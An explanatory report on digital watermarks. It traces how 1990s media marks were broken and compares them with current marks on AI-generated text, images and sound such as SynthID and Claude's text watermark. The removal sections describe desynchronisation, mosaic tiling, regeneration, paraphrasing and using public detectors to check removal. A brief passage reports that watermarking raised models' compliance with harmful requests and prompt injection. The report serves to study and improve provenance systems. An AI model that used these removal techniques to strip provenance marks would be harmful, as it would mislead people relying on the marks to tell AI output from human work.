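# Broken media watermarks and what they predict for marking AI outputs

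## What a watermark is and what attackers want from it

A digital watermark is a signal hidden in a picture, recording, film or text, too faint for people to notice but regular enough for software to find. Companies began using them in the 1990s, mainly to control copying and trace leaks, and researchers removed or forged many of them. Developers of generative AI now hide watermarks in their models' outputs so that others can tell where the outputs came from. Since August 2026, European Union law has required machine-readable marking of AI outputs. This report examines what we can learn about these newer marks from the media watermarks that were broken.

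The failures of older media watermarks only partly predict how marks on AI outputs will fare, because a mark that shows where an AI image came from has a different purpose and different attackers from a copyright mark. Research on digital watermarking grew quickly because the entertainment industry feared perfect digital copies. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, counted 2 publications on the subject in 1992 and 103 in 1998, and found many of the proposed techniques "surprisingly easy to circumvent". Kalker (2008), in *Past and Future of Digital Watermarking*, a talk from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, concluded that watermarking had made no major difference to copyright or copy protection, largely because its security was poorly understood.

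### Keys, detectors and errors

The embedder is the program that inserts the mark. It takes the content and a key, usually the seed of a random number generator, which fixes the pattern of the mark. The detector takes a file of unknown history and the same key, and outputs a decision or a score. Some marks carry no information beyond their presence, while others carry a payload, a string of bits that might encode a serial number, an owner or the name of an AI model.

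A watermark's security should depend only on keeping the key secret. Petitcolas and colleagues borrowed this rule from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, whose 1883 advice was to assume the opponent knows the method. Langelaar, Setyawan and Lagendijk (2000) explained in *A State-of-the-Art Overview* that, for watermarks, this means a person who knows exactly how the embedder and detector work should still be unable to find or remove the mark. This is harder than keeping a message unreadable, as a cipher must, because a watermark has to survive in a file that the attacker is free to alter.

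What a watermark should survive depends on its purpose. A robust mark survives ordinary processing, such as compression, and ideally also deliberate attempts at removal. A fragile mark breaks when somebody alters the content, so it can show whether a photograph offered as evidence in court has been altered.

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when a detector reports a mark on content that has none, and a miss, or false negative, occurs when it fails to report a mark that is there. The textbook *Digital Watermarking* treats such errors as inevitable even in the best systems, and leaves the designer to decide at the outset which rates are acceptable.

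A watermark is part of the content, unlike signed metadata, which is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to the file. The C2PA standard, whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, uses such records. The signature makes the record hard to fake, but anyone can copy the picture without the record and its signature.

Fingerprinting recognises known content by comparing it with stored descriptions, without embedding anything in it. (Writers in the 1990s also used "fingerprint" for a hidden serial number, which is a watermark.) Using it for AI outputs would require each developer to keep a record of everything its models produce. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) object in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI content, that such records need a lot of storage and coordination between companies, could expose private exchanges, and cannot cover open-source models.

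Steganography, finally, hides the existence of a message, so it fails if an observer detects the message, even without reading it. The owner of a watermark, by contrast, can announce that the mark is there and loses only when somebody removes or forges it. The theory of steganography is still relevant to watermarks that nobody can detect without the key.

### Four jobs, and who works against each

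Of all the uses for watermarks, copy control drew the most money and hope. Under a plan that Petitcolas and colleagues describe, home videos would carry no mark, television broadcasts would carry "copy once only" and commercial films "never copy", and consumer recorders would act accordingly. Encryption could not do this alone, because a film is unprotected once the player has decrypted it. The attackers are customers who want to make copies, and each of them has a detector at home inside the player. Hardly anybody gains by faking a "never copy" mark, so removal is nearly the whole threat. It needs to succeed only once per film, because one unmarked copy can supply everybody else.

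In forensic tracing, each recipient gets a differently marked copy, so a leaked copy identifies the leaker. The leaker wants to remove the mark or, better still, change it into someone else's. Recipients can also compare their copies to find the differences. The patent *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, which covers the method explained below, therefore calls for a mark that such groups cannot destroy by combining their copies. They should also be unable to produce a different valid mark, which would throw suspicion on an innocent customer.

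A mark can also serve as proof of ownership. An infringer may be able to undermine that proof without removing the mark. Petitcolas and colleagues call this an "interpretation attack", a term from work by Scott Craver and others. The obvious way to try it is to add a second mark and claim to have marked the file first. The file then supports both ownership claims in court, even though the detector works correctly.

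Marks on AI outputs are meant to show provenance. Zhao and colleagues list several hoped-for uses: readers could recognise machine-made misinformation, teachers could recognise machine-written essays, fraud filters could catch scam messages tailored to each victim, and developers could keep AI output out of their training data, where it tends to degrade later models. Propagandists, students and fraudsters all have reason to want the mark removed. But most people who post AI pictures online do not care whether a future model learns from them, so a mark that any determined attacker could strip would still help developers filter out much of the AI output.

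Forgery matters far more for provenance than it did for copy control. An attacker could forge a watermark to discredit a genuine photograph as AI-made, or to harm a company by putting its mark on vile text that its model never wrote. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a watermark could help show whether a model generated harmful content attributed to it, but this works only if outsiders cannot fake the mark.

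### How a spread-spectrum mark works

The best-known watermark design of the 1990s came from Ingemar Cox and colleagues at the electronics company NEC. It adapts spread-spectrum radio, which armed forces had developed since the mid-1940s to make their signals hard to jam or notice. The sender spreads a message thinly over a wide band of frequencies in a pattern set by a key. The signal looks like noise to outsiders, but a receiver with the key can recover the message even when, as Petitcolas and colleagues note, the signal is more than 100 times weaker than the background.

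The simplest version for pictures, which Langelaar and colleagues describe in detail, changes pixel brightness directly. The embedder uses the key to generate a random-looking pattern that assigns +1 to half the pixels and −1 to the other half. It multiplies the pattern by a small strength *a* and adds the result to the picture. With *a* = 1, half the pixels become one step brighter and half one step darker on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

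To look for the mark, the detector regenerates the pattern from the key. It subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and adds up the products. This operation is called correlation. In an unmarked picture, bright pixels fall on +1 about as often as on −1, so the products largely cancel. In a marked picture, each pixel adds an extra *a* to the sum, even where the embedder darkened it, because the −*a* is multiplied by −1. Over *n* pixels, this adds up to *na*.

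The cancelling is never perfect. If the brightness values have a spread (standard deviation) of *s*, the leftover from the picture itself is typically about *s*√*n*. Dividing the sum by this amount gives a score *z* that averages 0 for unmarked pictures and varies by about 1 either way. For a marked picture the expected score is

*z* = *an* / (*s*√*n*) = *a*√*n* / *s*.

A mark of strength 1 in a picture with a spread of 20 is twenty times weaker than the picture at any single pixel. A 256 by 256 pixel picture has √*n* = 256 and an expected score of 256/20 = 12.8. A 100 by 100 pixel piece cut from it scores 5, and a 32 by 32 piece scores 1.6, which an unmarked picture could easily reach by chance. These scores assume that the detector aligns the pattern exactly with the piece. If the pattern is off by a single pixel, it matches no better than one from a wrong key, and the expected score is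 0.

Where the designer puts the threshold, the score above which the detector reports a mark, fixes the false positive rate. Since the score of an unmarked picture is a sum of many small random terms, it closely follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. About 1 unmarked picture in 740 scores above 3, and about 1 in 3.5 million scores above 5. The price of a high threshold is paid in misses:

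| Marked piece | Pixels | Expected score | Missed at threshold 3 | Missed at threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 12.8 | practically none | practically none |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 2% | 50% |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 1.6 | 92% | over 99.9% |

At a threshold of 3, a service that checked a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly report about 1.35 million of them, compared with about 290 at a threshold of 5. Forensic tracing also produces false matches, because it tests one file against many patterns. A studio that compares one leaked film with the patterns of 10,000 customers makes 10,000 tests, and at a threshold of 3 it should expect about 13 innocent customers to match.

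Watermarks appeal largely because the designer can calculate this rate in advance. The rival approach looks for statistical traces that AI models leave by accident. Zhao and colleagues report that its error rates, measured on limited datasets, are typically no lower than 1 in 1,000, and that it offers no theoretical guarantee on false positives. The watermark's guarantee holds only if the bell curve describes real pictures well even at very rare scores, which has to be checked by experiment. A deployed detector can also abstain instead of answering yes or no. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of marking images at internet scale, lists deciding when to abstain among the problems of deployment.

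The scheme of Cox and colleagues differs from this simple version mainly in where it puts the mark. It first applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and then changes only the components that matter most to the eye. The mark should still be invisible, but it goes in these components because compression discards details people do not notice, along with any mark hidden in them, while an attacker who damages the important components spoils the picture. Each chosen component *v* becomes *v*(1 + *αw*), where *w* is a random number from the key's pattern and *α* is a small strength, so large components change more than small ones.

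For detection, Cox and colleagues compare the suspect picture with the original, recover a possibly damaged copy of the pattern and correlate it with the true one. The comparison removes almost all the background that would otherwise drown out the mark. An undamaged pattern of 1,000 numbers scores about √1,000, or 32, on the same scale as above. Petitcolas and colleagues judged the method very robust against compression, rescaling, and printing and scanning, but named as drawbacks that the detector needs the original and that the mark carries a single bit. Needing the original would make the method impractical for AI provenance, because a developer that kept the original of every output could look the picture up without a watermark. Marks on AI outputs therefore need a blind detector, which works from the suspect file and the key alone and so has to find the mark against the full background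 *s*.

### The price of a stronger mark

Doubling the strength *a* doubles *z*, so a designer can raise a weak score by making the mark stronger. A stronger mark tolerates more damage: if compression wipes out half its strength, a picture that would have scored 25.6 still scores 12.8. But it also changes the picture more. When Langelaar and colleagues tested a uniform mark on a standard photograph, a strength of 2 passed unnoticed and anything stronger left visible blemishes. A mark shows first in smooth areas such as sky. The researchers could hide about twice the energy by putting more of the mark around edges and in rough textures, where the eye is less sensitive. That raises *a* by roughly 40 per cent, but it made the mark only slightly more robust.

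Another way is to reduce *s* without changing the mark. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, while neighbouring values in the pattern are unrelated, so a filter that brings out the differences between neighbours suppresses the picture more than the mark. Langelaar and colleagues found that filtering before correlation made detection after JPEG compression significantly more reliable. The filtering doesn't affect the picture's visible quality, because it happens only in the detector.

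A larger payload leaves fewer pixels for each bit. One way to embed many bits is to cut the picture into tiles and give each tile one bit, adding the pattern for a 1 and subtracting it for a 0, so that the sign of the tile's score gives the bit. Copy control can work with a single bit, but Langelaar and colleagues cite estimates of 60 to 70 bits for a proper copyright notice. Cutting the 256 by 256 picture into tiles of 32 by 32 gives 64 bits, but each tile has an expected score of only 1.6, so about 1 bit in 18 comes out wrong even when nobody has altered the file. Error-correcting codes can repair this, but they use more pixels per bit. For a 512 by 512 photograph, Langelaar and colleagues put the practical capacity at about 50 bits with a mark of strength 1, 200 with strength 2 and 500 with strength 3, though the mark of strength 3 was visible in their own test.

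So robustness, invisibility and payload compete, and the owner and the attacker balance them differently. The owner has to satisfy every paying customer that the picture is unharmed. Pirates, as Petitcolas and colleagues remark, often accept worse quality than owners do, so they can damage the content more than the embedder did. Current AI marks face the same constraints. The system in *SynthID-Image* adds its mark after a model has made the picture. This lets it work with any image generator but tightly limits how much it may alter quality and how long it may take. Its designers adjust the payload to each use.

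## How AI systems mark text, images and sound

A spread-spectrum mark can be hidden in a photograph because nobody notices if a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Swapping one word for another visibly changes a text, but a language model chooses many of its words at random, and its developer can hide a mark in those choices. The developer uses a secret key to make them and can later test whether a text fits the key.

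### Random choices under a secret key

A large language model, the kind of AI behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, writes one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model typically has 50,000 or more to choose from. At each step the model gives every token a probability based on the text so far. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and", after which a model might give "overcast" a probability of 60 per cent, "grey" 40 per cent and "sugary" practically none. Software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

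Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, worked out what he believes was the first watermark for such models in autumn 2022. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given that November, proposes replacing the random draw with a pseudorandom one, which looks random to anybody without the key. The key and the last few tokens fix a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the candidate's probability. Suppose *r* is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". Then "overcast" gets 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and "grey" gets 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software writes "grey". The exponent penalises unlikely tokens just enough that, over all possible values of *r*, the software still picks "overcast" 60 per cent of the time.

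The chosen tokens tend to have a high *r*. To measure this, the detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. It recalculates *r* for each token and adds −ln(1 − *r*) to a running total. A token in unmarked text adds 1 on average. A marked token adds 1.5 on average if the model had two equally likely options, and about 2.1 if it had four. If the model had only one option, a marked token adds 1 on average, the same as an unmarked one.

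Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype of the scheme, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal. OpenAI never released it. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would leave for a competitor that did not mark its text. Other researchers have since strengthened the scheme so that nobody without the key can feasibly tell marked text from unmarked text.

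### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme with a simpler test. Before each new token, the software uses a hash function to turn the previous token into a random-looking number that is always the same for the same token. It then uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half.

In the strict version, the model may use only green tokens. This gives a strong mark but spoils some sentences, because "Obama" may be red after "Barack". The softer version adds a bonus, *δ*, to the model's raw score for every green token before the software turns the scores into probabilities. The bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by *e*^*δ*, or about 7.4 when *δ* = 2. If a green and a red token were equally likely before, the model now picks the green one over the red one 88 per cent of the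 time. But a red token that had a 99.9 per cent chance keeps at least 99.3 per cent, so the bonus has little effect where only one word fits.

The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. About half the tokens in unmarked text are green by chance. If *G* out of *T* tokens are green, the score is

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2).

A text with 120 green tokens in 200 scores 20/7.07, or about 2.8. One with 600 in 1,000 scores 100/15.8, or about 6.3. Both are 60 per cent green, but about one unmarked text in 430 would reach 2.8, and only one in several billion would reach 6.3. A mark is easier to detect in a longer text, just as it is in a picture with more pixels. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at 4, for a false positive rate of about 1 in 30,000, so their detector would classify the 200-token text as unmarked.

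Most marked texts contain far more green tokens than that. With *δ* = 2, a small open model produced 200-token passages with 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4 per cent of them. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of tokens, typically because it was reproducing human writing from its training data.

The false positive rate also depends on each token being an independent coin toss. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name fifty times contains fifty green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

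### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which marks Gemini's answers, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with three rounds:

1. The software combines the key with the last few tokens (four in their experiments) to produce a seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary three scores, one per round, each of them 0 or 1.
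3. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely token may appear several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In round one, the candidate with the higher first score goes through, and a random choice breaks ties. The four winners compete on their second scores and the last two on their third. The overall winner becomes the next token.

If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely in a single round, and "grey" has a score of 1 and "overcast" has 0, "overcast" wins only if the software draws it twice. That happens one time in four, so "grey" comes out 75 per cent of the time. But another seed is just as likely to favour "overcast", and averaged over all seeds each word keeps its 50 per cent chance. Dathathri and colleagues call a mark with this property non-distortionary. Green lists lack this property. If a token has a 90 per cent chance against a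 single alternative and *δ* = 2, its chance rises to about 98.5 per cent when only it is green but falls to about 55 per cent when only the alternative is green. Its average over all possible lists is about 83 per cent. SynthID-Text also has a distortionary setting, with more than two candidates per match, which gives a stronger mark but somewhat lowers quality.

Detection software averages the scores of all the tokens over all the rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because earlier rounds have used up some of the randomness. The marking software leaves a token unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the response, since repeating the same bias can send the text into a loop.

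In tests on small open models, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in texts of the same length, especially at low temperatures. The tests allowed a false positive rate of 1 per cent, at which a university checking 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100. The university would therefore need a stricter threshold, which requires longer texts. A detector that declines to judge uncertain texts also has a lower error rate on the rest.

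### Text with little room for a mark

Each of these schemes needs entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next word are. Factual text often has very little. Anthropic, whose watermark for Claude is a version of SynthID-Text, gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". A person would write the same word, so it is no evidence of who wrote the sentence.

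Proofreading leaves even less room for a mark, because nearly all the words come from the human author. Suppose a model corrects 30 tokens in a 1,000-token essay and all 30 corrections are green. About 485 of the other 970 tokens are green by chance, so the total is 515 and the score is only 0.9. A translation carries a full mark because the model chooses every word. A reader who detects a mark can therefore tell that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it.

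Computer code has to be exact in many places, and Anthropic says it generally carries less of a mark than other text. Aaronson is more optimistic and expects most code to have plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing, and can write *a* + *b* or *b* + *a*. Both could be right, since a long program may contain enough small choices for a reliable score even if a short function does not.

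Progress in AI may leave less room for a mark in text. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can make their answers less varied. Editing also weakens a mark. Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and paraphrasing the text with another model can easily remove it.

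### Effects on what the model writes

Aaronson argues that marking text need not reduce its quality, because nearly every answer was already a random pick from a vast number of about equally good ones. The technology blogger John Gruber, responding to Anthropic's announcement, doubted that a detectable signal could be placed in the choice of words without affecting the meaning. His objection is stronger against green lists, which do change the model's probabilities.

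Google DeepMind tested whether marking text changed users' ratings by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 per cent, both well within what chance would produce. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Marking slowed a small model by 0.57 per cent.

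These results are good evidence that users do not notice the mark, but weaker evidence about rare but important decisions, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Average ratings will hardly move if only a few refusals change, or if changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* (September 2026) looked for such changes by comparing marked and unmarked runs of six models, using SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting. The mark changed which requests the models refused and which software tools they called when acting as agents. On some models it changed behaviour more than adjusting the temperature did. *Watermarking IA* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the study, gives figures for prompt injection, an attack that inserts hostile instructions into a model's input. Under this attack, the share of changed responses from Google's Gemma-3-27b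 rose from 6.0 to 23.5 per cent. The largest increase in compliance with harmful requests was 12.5 percentage points.

Lasso Security sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and the largest shift it found is unlikely to be typical. But its finding is compatible with the theory. A non-distortionary mark preserves the model's probabilities on average over many seeds, while a deployed model uses a particular key. When the same few tokens come before a decision, that key tilts the decision the same way every time. In the one-round example above, a word with even odds fell to 25 per cent. If that word began a refusal, the model would refuse less often in that context. A different key might make it refuse more often, and Lasso Security did find that the effect depended on the key. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, 2025),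 an earlier academic paper, analysed the same kind of harm and ways to reduce it. A developer can check for the problem by running its safety tests with the mark on and the real key in place.

### Marks in pictures, video and sound

Google's SynthID-Image, which marks finished pictures, uses two neural networks instead of the fixed pattern and correlation of the 1990s. The encoder makes faint changes across the picture, and the decoder reads them. Developers usually train such a pair together. Software compresses, crops or otherwise damages the marked pictures, and training adjusts both networks until people cannot see the mark but the decoder can read it despite the damage.

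The decoder scores whether a mark is present and separately recovers a payload. SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel picture, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). That is within the range Langelaar and colleagues gave in 2000 for unnoticeable marks, so neural networks have not obviously allowed much larger payloads.

Google tested SynthID-O against 30 kinds of change, including compression, rotation, noise and added overlays. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, SynthID-O detected 99.72 per cent of marked pictures, compared with 83.37 per cent for the next best method. When Google applied several changes at full strength to the same picture, the figures were 98.06 and 55.96 per cent. Google chose the tests and the settings, and they cover everyday processing, which a watermark can survive more easily than a determined attack. Google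 sets its thresholds by comparing each score with those of marked and unmarked pictures it has set aside, so it does not have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

*SynthID-Image* describes quality as the goal that decides many of the other trade-offs. Its designers assess quality mainly by having people judge difficult pictures, and they leave some content unmarked, such as logos in flat colour, because the mark would show. Marking should also be fast, adding less than 10 per cent to the time it takes to generate a picture. Detection has to be fast too, because platforms may eventually check most of what people share.

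The designers' threat model covers removing and forging marks, stealing the system's secrets, and attempting to build a working copy of its networks. The severity of each threat depends on what outsiders can access. Google can, for example, limit how often anyone queries the detector or give trusted customers only the encoder. Because the system uses neural networks, tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can also cause errors. The designers consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. They can update the decoder as new attacks appear, but it must still read the marks in pictures already in circulation.

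A developer can also mark a picture as it is generated. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. The developer uses a key to choose starting noise that looks random but contains a pattern. To find the mark, software runs the process approximately backwards, estimates the starting noise and tests it for that pattern. This method avoids adding faint changes to the finished picture. *SynthID-Image* notes that some schemes that mark content during generation provably preserve quality but can make the outputs less varied. Detection usually requires the original generator or a similar one, and running it backwards takes far longer than running a decoder once.

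SynthID puts its mark in the waveform of a sound recording. It marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so Gemini can report, for example, a mark in the audio from the tenth to the twentieth second and none in the frames. This helps when somebody has put an AI voice over real footage.

### Signed metadata and the screenshot problem

When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG, it attaches signed metadata in the C2PA format and adds no hidden mark to the picture. The metadata record states that Claude made or processed the file, and it includes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. The software signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to confirm that the record belongs to the picture. The public key does not help anyone forge a record. The detector for a text watermark, by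 contrast, uses the same secret key as the generator, so the developer cannot safely share the detector.

A screenshot loses the record because it copies only the colours on the screen into a new file. Converting or re-saving a file can also lose it, and some platforms strip it when users upload pictures. A screenshot does copy a watermark in the pixels, along with the rest of the image.

Signed metadata can also identify real photographs. InfoQ (2026) reported that the camera app on Google's recent Pixel phones would attach C2PA records to pictures and video to certify that AI did not generate them.

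### Marks in use

Google's use of SynthID has grown quickly. Google's *SynthID Detector* reported over 10 billion marked items in May 2025. A year later the company counted over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026 the total had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These figures count the marks that Google and its partners have added. They do not show how many marks are still detectable, or what share of all AI content they cover.

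Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Previously only selected testers could use it, although anyone could check files through Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners whose marks the detector recognises, with Apple to follow. The detector accepts images, video and audio, but not text. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo 2026) reports that Google bars bulk queries, which matters because attackers can use a public detector to check whether their changes have worked. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, notes that internet users have already built tools that they say remove SynthID marks.

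On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude, meant to comply with the EU's AI Act. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking to one region. The mark carries no information about the user. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text marks on all the company's current models and many older ones. On several of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or related settings.

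Checking text for Claude's watermark is harder than checking a picture for SynthID. In August Anthropic promised a detection service for other companies' software "soon", and Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to use it. He had criticised Google for restricting detection of Gemini's text so heavily that the mark was of little use to teachers. As of early December 2026, Claude's text detector was still in private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups could apply for access, as could some companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. The public could check a file's signed metadata for free but could not test a passage of text.

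## Removing a mark without knowing how it works

People who want to remove a watermark usually have the marked file but not the key or the detector. They can still change the file in ways that leave it just as useful and hope that the mark is lost. In the late 1990s this was enough to defeat most commercial picture watermarks. Attackers can now also use generative models to remake a whole picture or text, which is more powerful than only distorting it.

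### Small distortions

In November 1997 Markus Kuhn, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, released *StirMark*, a free program that imitates printing a picture and scanning it back in. The program moves the corners of the picture by small random amounts, which stretches, shears, shifts or rotates it slightly, and then recalculates each pixel from its surroundings (Kuhn, 1997). It also alters the colour values slightly. The damage is practically invisible after one pass but visible after several.

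This is a form of desynchronisation, and a correlation detector fails if the mark is misaligned by even one pixel. The detector can correct for a uniform shift by trying different shifts until one fits, but StirMark moves different parts of the picture by different amounts, so no single shift fits. By default it can move a corner by 2 per cent of the picture's size, or about 10 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture. Suppose the displacement grows evenly from nothing at the top left to 10 pixels, both horizontally and vertically, at the bottom right. It then grows by one pixel about every 50 pixels, so each shift the detector tries lines up only one patch about 50 pixels square. With the mark from the earlier example (strength 1, in a picture with a spread of 20), the undistorted picture would score 25.6. At any one of these shifts, the distorted picture would score about 0.2, and the matching patch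 on its own would score only 2.5.

Trying many shifts also produces false positives, because each shift is a separate test. A search of up to 10 pixels in every direction takes 441 tests. At a threshold of 3, up to 45 per cent of unmarked pictures would pass at least one. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts this to about 1 in 8,000, but the patch that scores 2.5 then has little chance of passing.

Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998), in *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, tried StirMark on the NEC method of Cox and colleagues, whose detector has the advantage of comparing the picture with the original. The score fell from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the threshold for reporting a mark. They also attacked commercial products, including SysCoP, SureSign, EIKONAmark and Digimarc's PictureMarc, which came with Adobe Photoshop and Corel Draw. Kuhn had not designed StirMark against any particular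 product, but it defeated most of the schemes on the market. He had found that it could defeat every tool he tried "more or less reliably", especially when JPEG compression followed. These demonstrations did not give a removal rate for each product.

Sound recordings had the same weakness. Some audio marks altered particular samples chosen by the key. Petitcolas and colleagues deleted or repeated one sample at random in every 500, so the detector checked the wrong samples. In a voice recording, they could alter as many as one sample in 50 with no audible effect. Echo hiding, which stores bits in echoes too short to hear, survived this attack. To remove it, the researchers had to know how it worked and write a program that found and cancelled the echoes.

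### The mosaic attack

Some companies ran crawlers, programs that searched the web for pictures carrying their customers' marks. The mosaic attack hides a picture from a crawler without changing any pixels. It cuts the picture into tiles and places them side by side on a web page, where the browser displays them as one picture. The crawler downloads each tile separately and finds no mark in any of them.

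The information hiding homepage's *‘mosaïc’ attack* explains that marking methods had difficulty with pictures smaller than about 100 by 100 pixels. In its example, cutting a 350 by 280 picture marked with PictureMarc into six tiles was enough to make the mark unreadable. The correlation score grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so each of six equal tiles scores about 2.4 times lower than the whole picture. A crawler could reassemble the page as a browser does, but this took far more computing time.

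The mosaic attack matters less for AI pictures on social media, because the platform receives each picture as a single file and can check it on upload. But short AI-written posts have the same problem as small tiles.

### What marks now survive

Designers responded by making marks easier to realign. Joseph Ó Ruanaidh and Shelby Pereira, for example, proposed hiding the mark in a mathematical transform of the picture that turns rotation and scaling into shifts. Petitcolas and colleagues expected attackers to find other distortions, and left open whether any mark could withstand a distortion designed to defeat it. StirMark became a standard test. Kuhn had proposed it as a minimum requirement, and *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007) recommended it as a benchmark ten years later.

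*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, October 2026) is the widest recent comparison of freely available marks. It reports tests of 25 image configurations (different schemes, or the same scheme at different strengths) on 85 pictures with 14 routine changes. After ordinary JPEG compression, Pixel Seal, the best all-round scheme, recovered 98.8 per cent of its payload bits. A simple scheme without neural networks recovered 51.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

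Cropping caused much larger differences between the neural schemes. When the researchers kept only the middle half of the width and height, TrustMark and Video Seal did no better than guessing. Pixel Seal recovered 83 per cent of its bits, and WAM, which looks for the mark separately at each pixel, recovered 96 per cent. So a developer can choose a mark that survives severe cropping, but can't assume that a mark which does well on compression will do so.

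Results for sound and video were equally uneven. One version of the audio mark AudioSeal kept 99.9 per cent of its bits after conversion to telephone quality and back, but another, which placed most of its signal at higher frequencies, could be read no better than by chance. In video, Pixel Seal and Video Seal at their default strength each failed on one of six clips after ordinary compression. Doubling the strength fixed this but made the picture worse. At the highest strength tested, Video Seal became less reliable again, because compression damaged the strong signal and the detector had not learned to read a mark that strong.

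These robustness figures should be read alongside the false positive rate. TrustMark uses an error-correcting code to repair damaged payloads, and its detector reports a mark whenever the repair succeeds. Random bits from an unmarked picture are sometimes close enough to a valid code for the repair to succeed. The detector checked each unmarked picture in four forms and, depending on the version, reported a mark in at least one form for 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of the pictures. Kazempourradi and colleagues got rid of these errors by requiring at least 74 of the 100 bits to match a payload known in advance. Random bits would do that less than once in a million tries. A developer that puts the same payload in all its pictures could use such a test.

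Their image tests covered compression, resizing, cropping, blur and brightness, but no rotation or bending of the StirMark kind, and did not include SynthID. These tests and Google's own tests of SynthID-O, which did include rotation, show how well marks survive ordinary sharing rather than deliberate removal.

### Having a model remake the picture

Regeneration usually means adding noise to a picture and having a generative model remove it. The model has learned what pictures generally look like, so it can restore a convincing sky or face but is unlikely to restore a faint pattern that makes no visible difference. Xuandong Zhao and others proved in 2023 that this removes invisible marks added to the pixels of a finished picture, a result that Kazempourradi and colleagues cite as a limit on what their own benchmark can show. The reasoning is that an invisible mark changes a picture only slightly,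 so enough noise makes the marked and unmarked versions nearly impossible to tell apart, and no later processing can bring the difference back. But with more noise, the model also has to fill in more of the picture, so the result may differ visibly from the original.

UnMarker, an attack from the University of Waterloo, looks for the mark more directly. In the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, the computer scientist Urs Hengartner argues that a mark can be both invisible and robust only if it changes how brightness varies across the picture. UnMarker therefore looks for unusual frequencies, meaning fine or coarse patterns that stand out statistically, and distorts them. It needs no information about the particular scheme. Similar reasoning had led Cox and colleagues to mark the components that matter most to the eye, but attackers can also use it to work out where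 to look.

Attackers who know the watermarking method but not the key remove marks more successfully than attackers who know neither, according to *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein, 2026). "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, tested both kinds of attacker.

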